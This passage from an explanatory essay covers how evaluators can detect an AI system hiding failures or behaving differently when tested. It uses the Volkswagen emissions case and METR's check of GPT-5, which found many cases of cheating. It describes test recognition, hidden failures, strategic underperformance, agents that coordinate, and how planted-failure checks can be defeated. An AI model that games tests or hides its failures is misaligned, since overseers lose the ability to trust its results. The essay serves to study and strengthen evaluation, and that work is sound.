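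The agents' runs were also not independent trials, because agents shared what they learned, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. If 20 independent agents each have a 10% chance of misbehaving, the chance that none of them misbehaves is 12%. If instead there is a 10% chance that they all misbehave together and otherwise none do, the chance of a clean record is 90%. A clean record from agents that communicate can therefore be much weaker evidence than one from the same number of independent agents.

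### Which remedies still work?

An independent count of trials exposes a system that hides failures or discards whole batches. In the example, it reduced the probability of concealment from 52% to 11%. But the system must have no control over the counter, and a count cannot detect a change in the outcomes themselves. Volkswagen's cars would have produced the same laboratory results even if somebody had counted every test.

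A record that the system cannot alter has the same limitation, but it can show both how many attempts the system made and how it reached a result. The logs in Luo and colleagues' study showed both. If the system writes its own log, though, the log is partly the system's own account of what it did. METR had the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, so it did not have to rely on one source. But the same agents had produced both records, so the records were not fully independent.

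Planted failures can be used to measure how many real failures reach a record only if the system cannot tell planted failures from real ones. Otherwise, it could let all the planted failures through and hide all its own, and the measured catch rate would be 100%.

To find out whether a system behaves differently in tests, an evaluator can disguise the tests or examine ordinary use, as Thompson and colleagues did by taking the cars onto the road. The disguise does not have to be perfect. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time in ordinary use and never fails in a test it recognises. If it has a 50% chance of recognising each of 200 disguised tests, the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 30,000. If it has a 95% chance of recognising each one, the chance of seeing no failures is 37%, so a clean result is weak evidence of reliability. This assumes that the tests it does not recognise are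 as difficult as the rest. If it recognises every test that would otherwise make it fail, the evaluator will see no failures at all.

### Suspicion can explain any record

An obvious objection is that somebody must show, for each system, that it influences what is recorded. Otherwise, anyone who suspects concealment can treat a clean record as proof of good hiding and a bad one as proof of bad behaviour, so no result would count in the system's favour.

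The probabilities in the 20-result example support part of this reply. The probability of concealment reached 52% largely because it began at 33%. If it had begun at 1%, with the rest divided equally between the honest hypotheses, the clean record would have raised it only to about 2%. A vague suspicion that a dishonest system might show any number of failures from 0 to 20, all equally likely, gives a clean record a probability of only 1/21. A clean record is about 17 times more likely if the system is honest and has a 1% failure rate.

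The conclusion also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. After 500 clean results, an observer who initially gave concealment a 1% probability would raise it to about 75%, because a system that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times. But an honest system that fails once in 10,000 trials would have a 95% chance of producing the same record, so an observer who never considered such a reliable system would mistake its reliability for concealment.

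Evidence that one system cheats on tests does not show that another does. Yacobucci notes that other diesel cars had exceeded emissions limits on the road, but that only Volkswagen was accused at the time of using software to defeat the tests. Emissions can be higher on the road than in the laboratory for innocent reasons, such as hills. Similarly, a model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it.

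Volkswagen's laboratory results would never have revealed the influence on them, so it is unreasonable to demand that a suspect record do so. A critic can fairly be asked for an observation that would differ if the system were honest, such as a count of trials or a measurement on the road. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.
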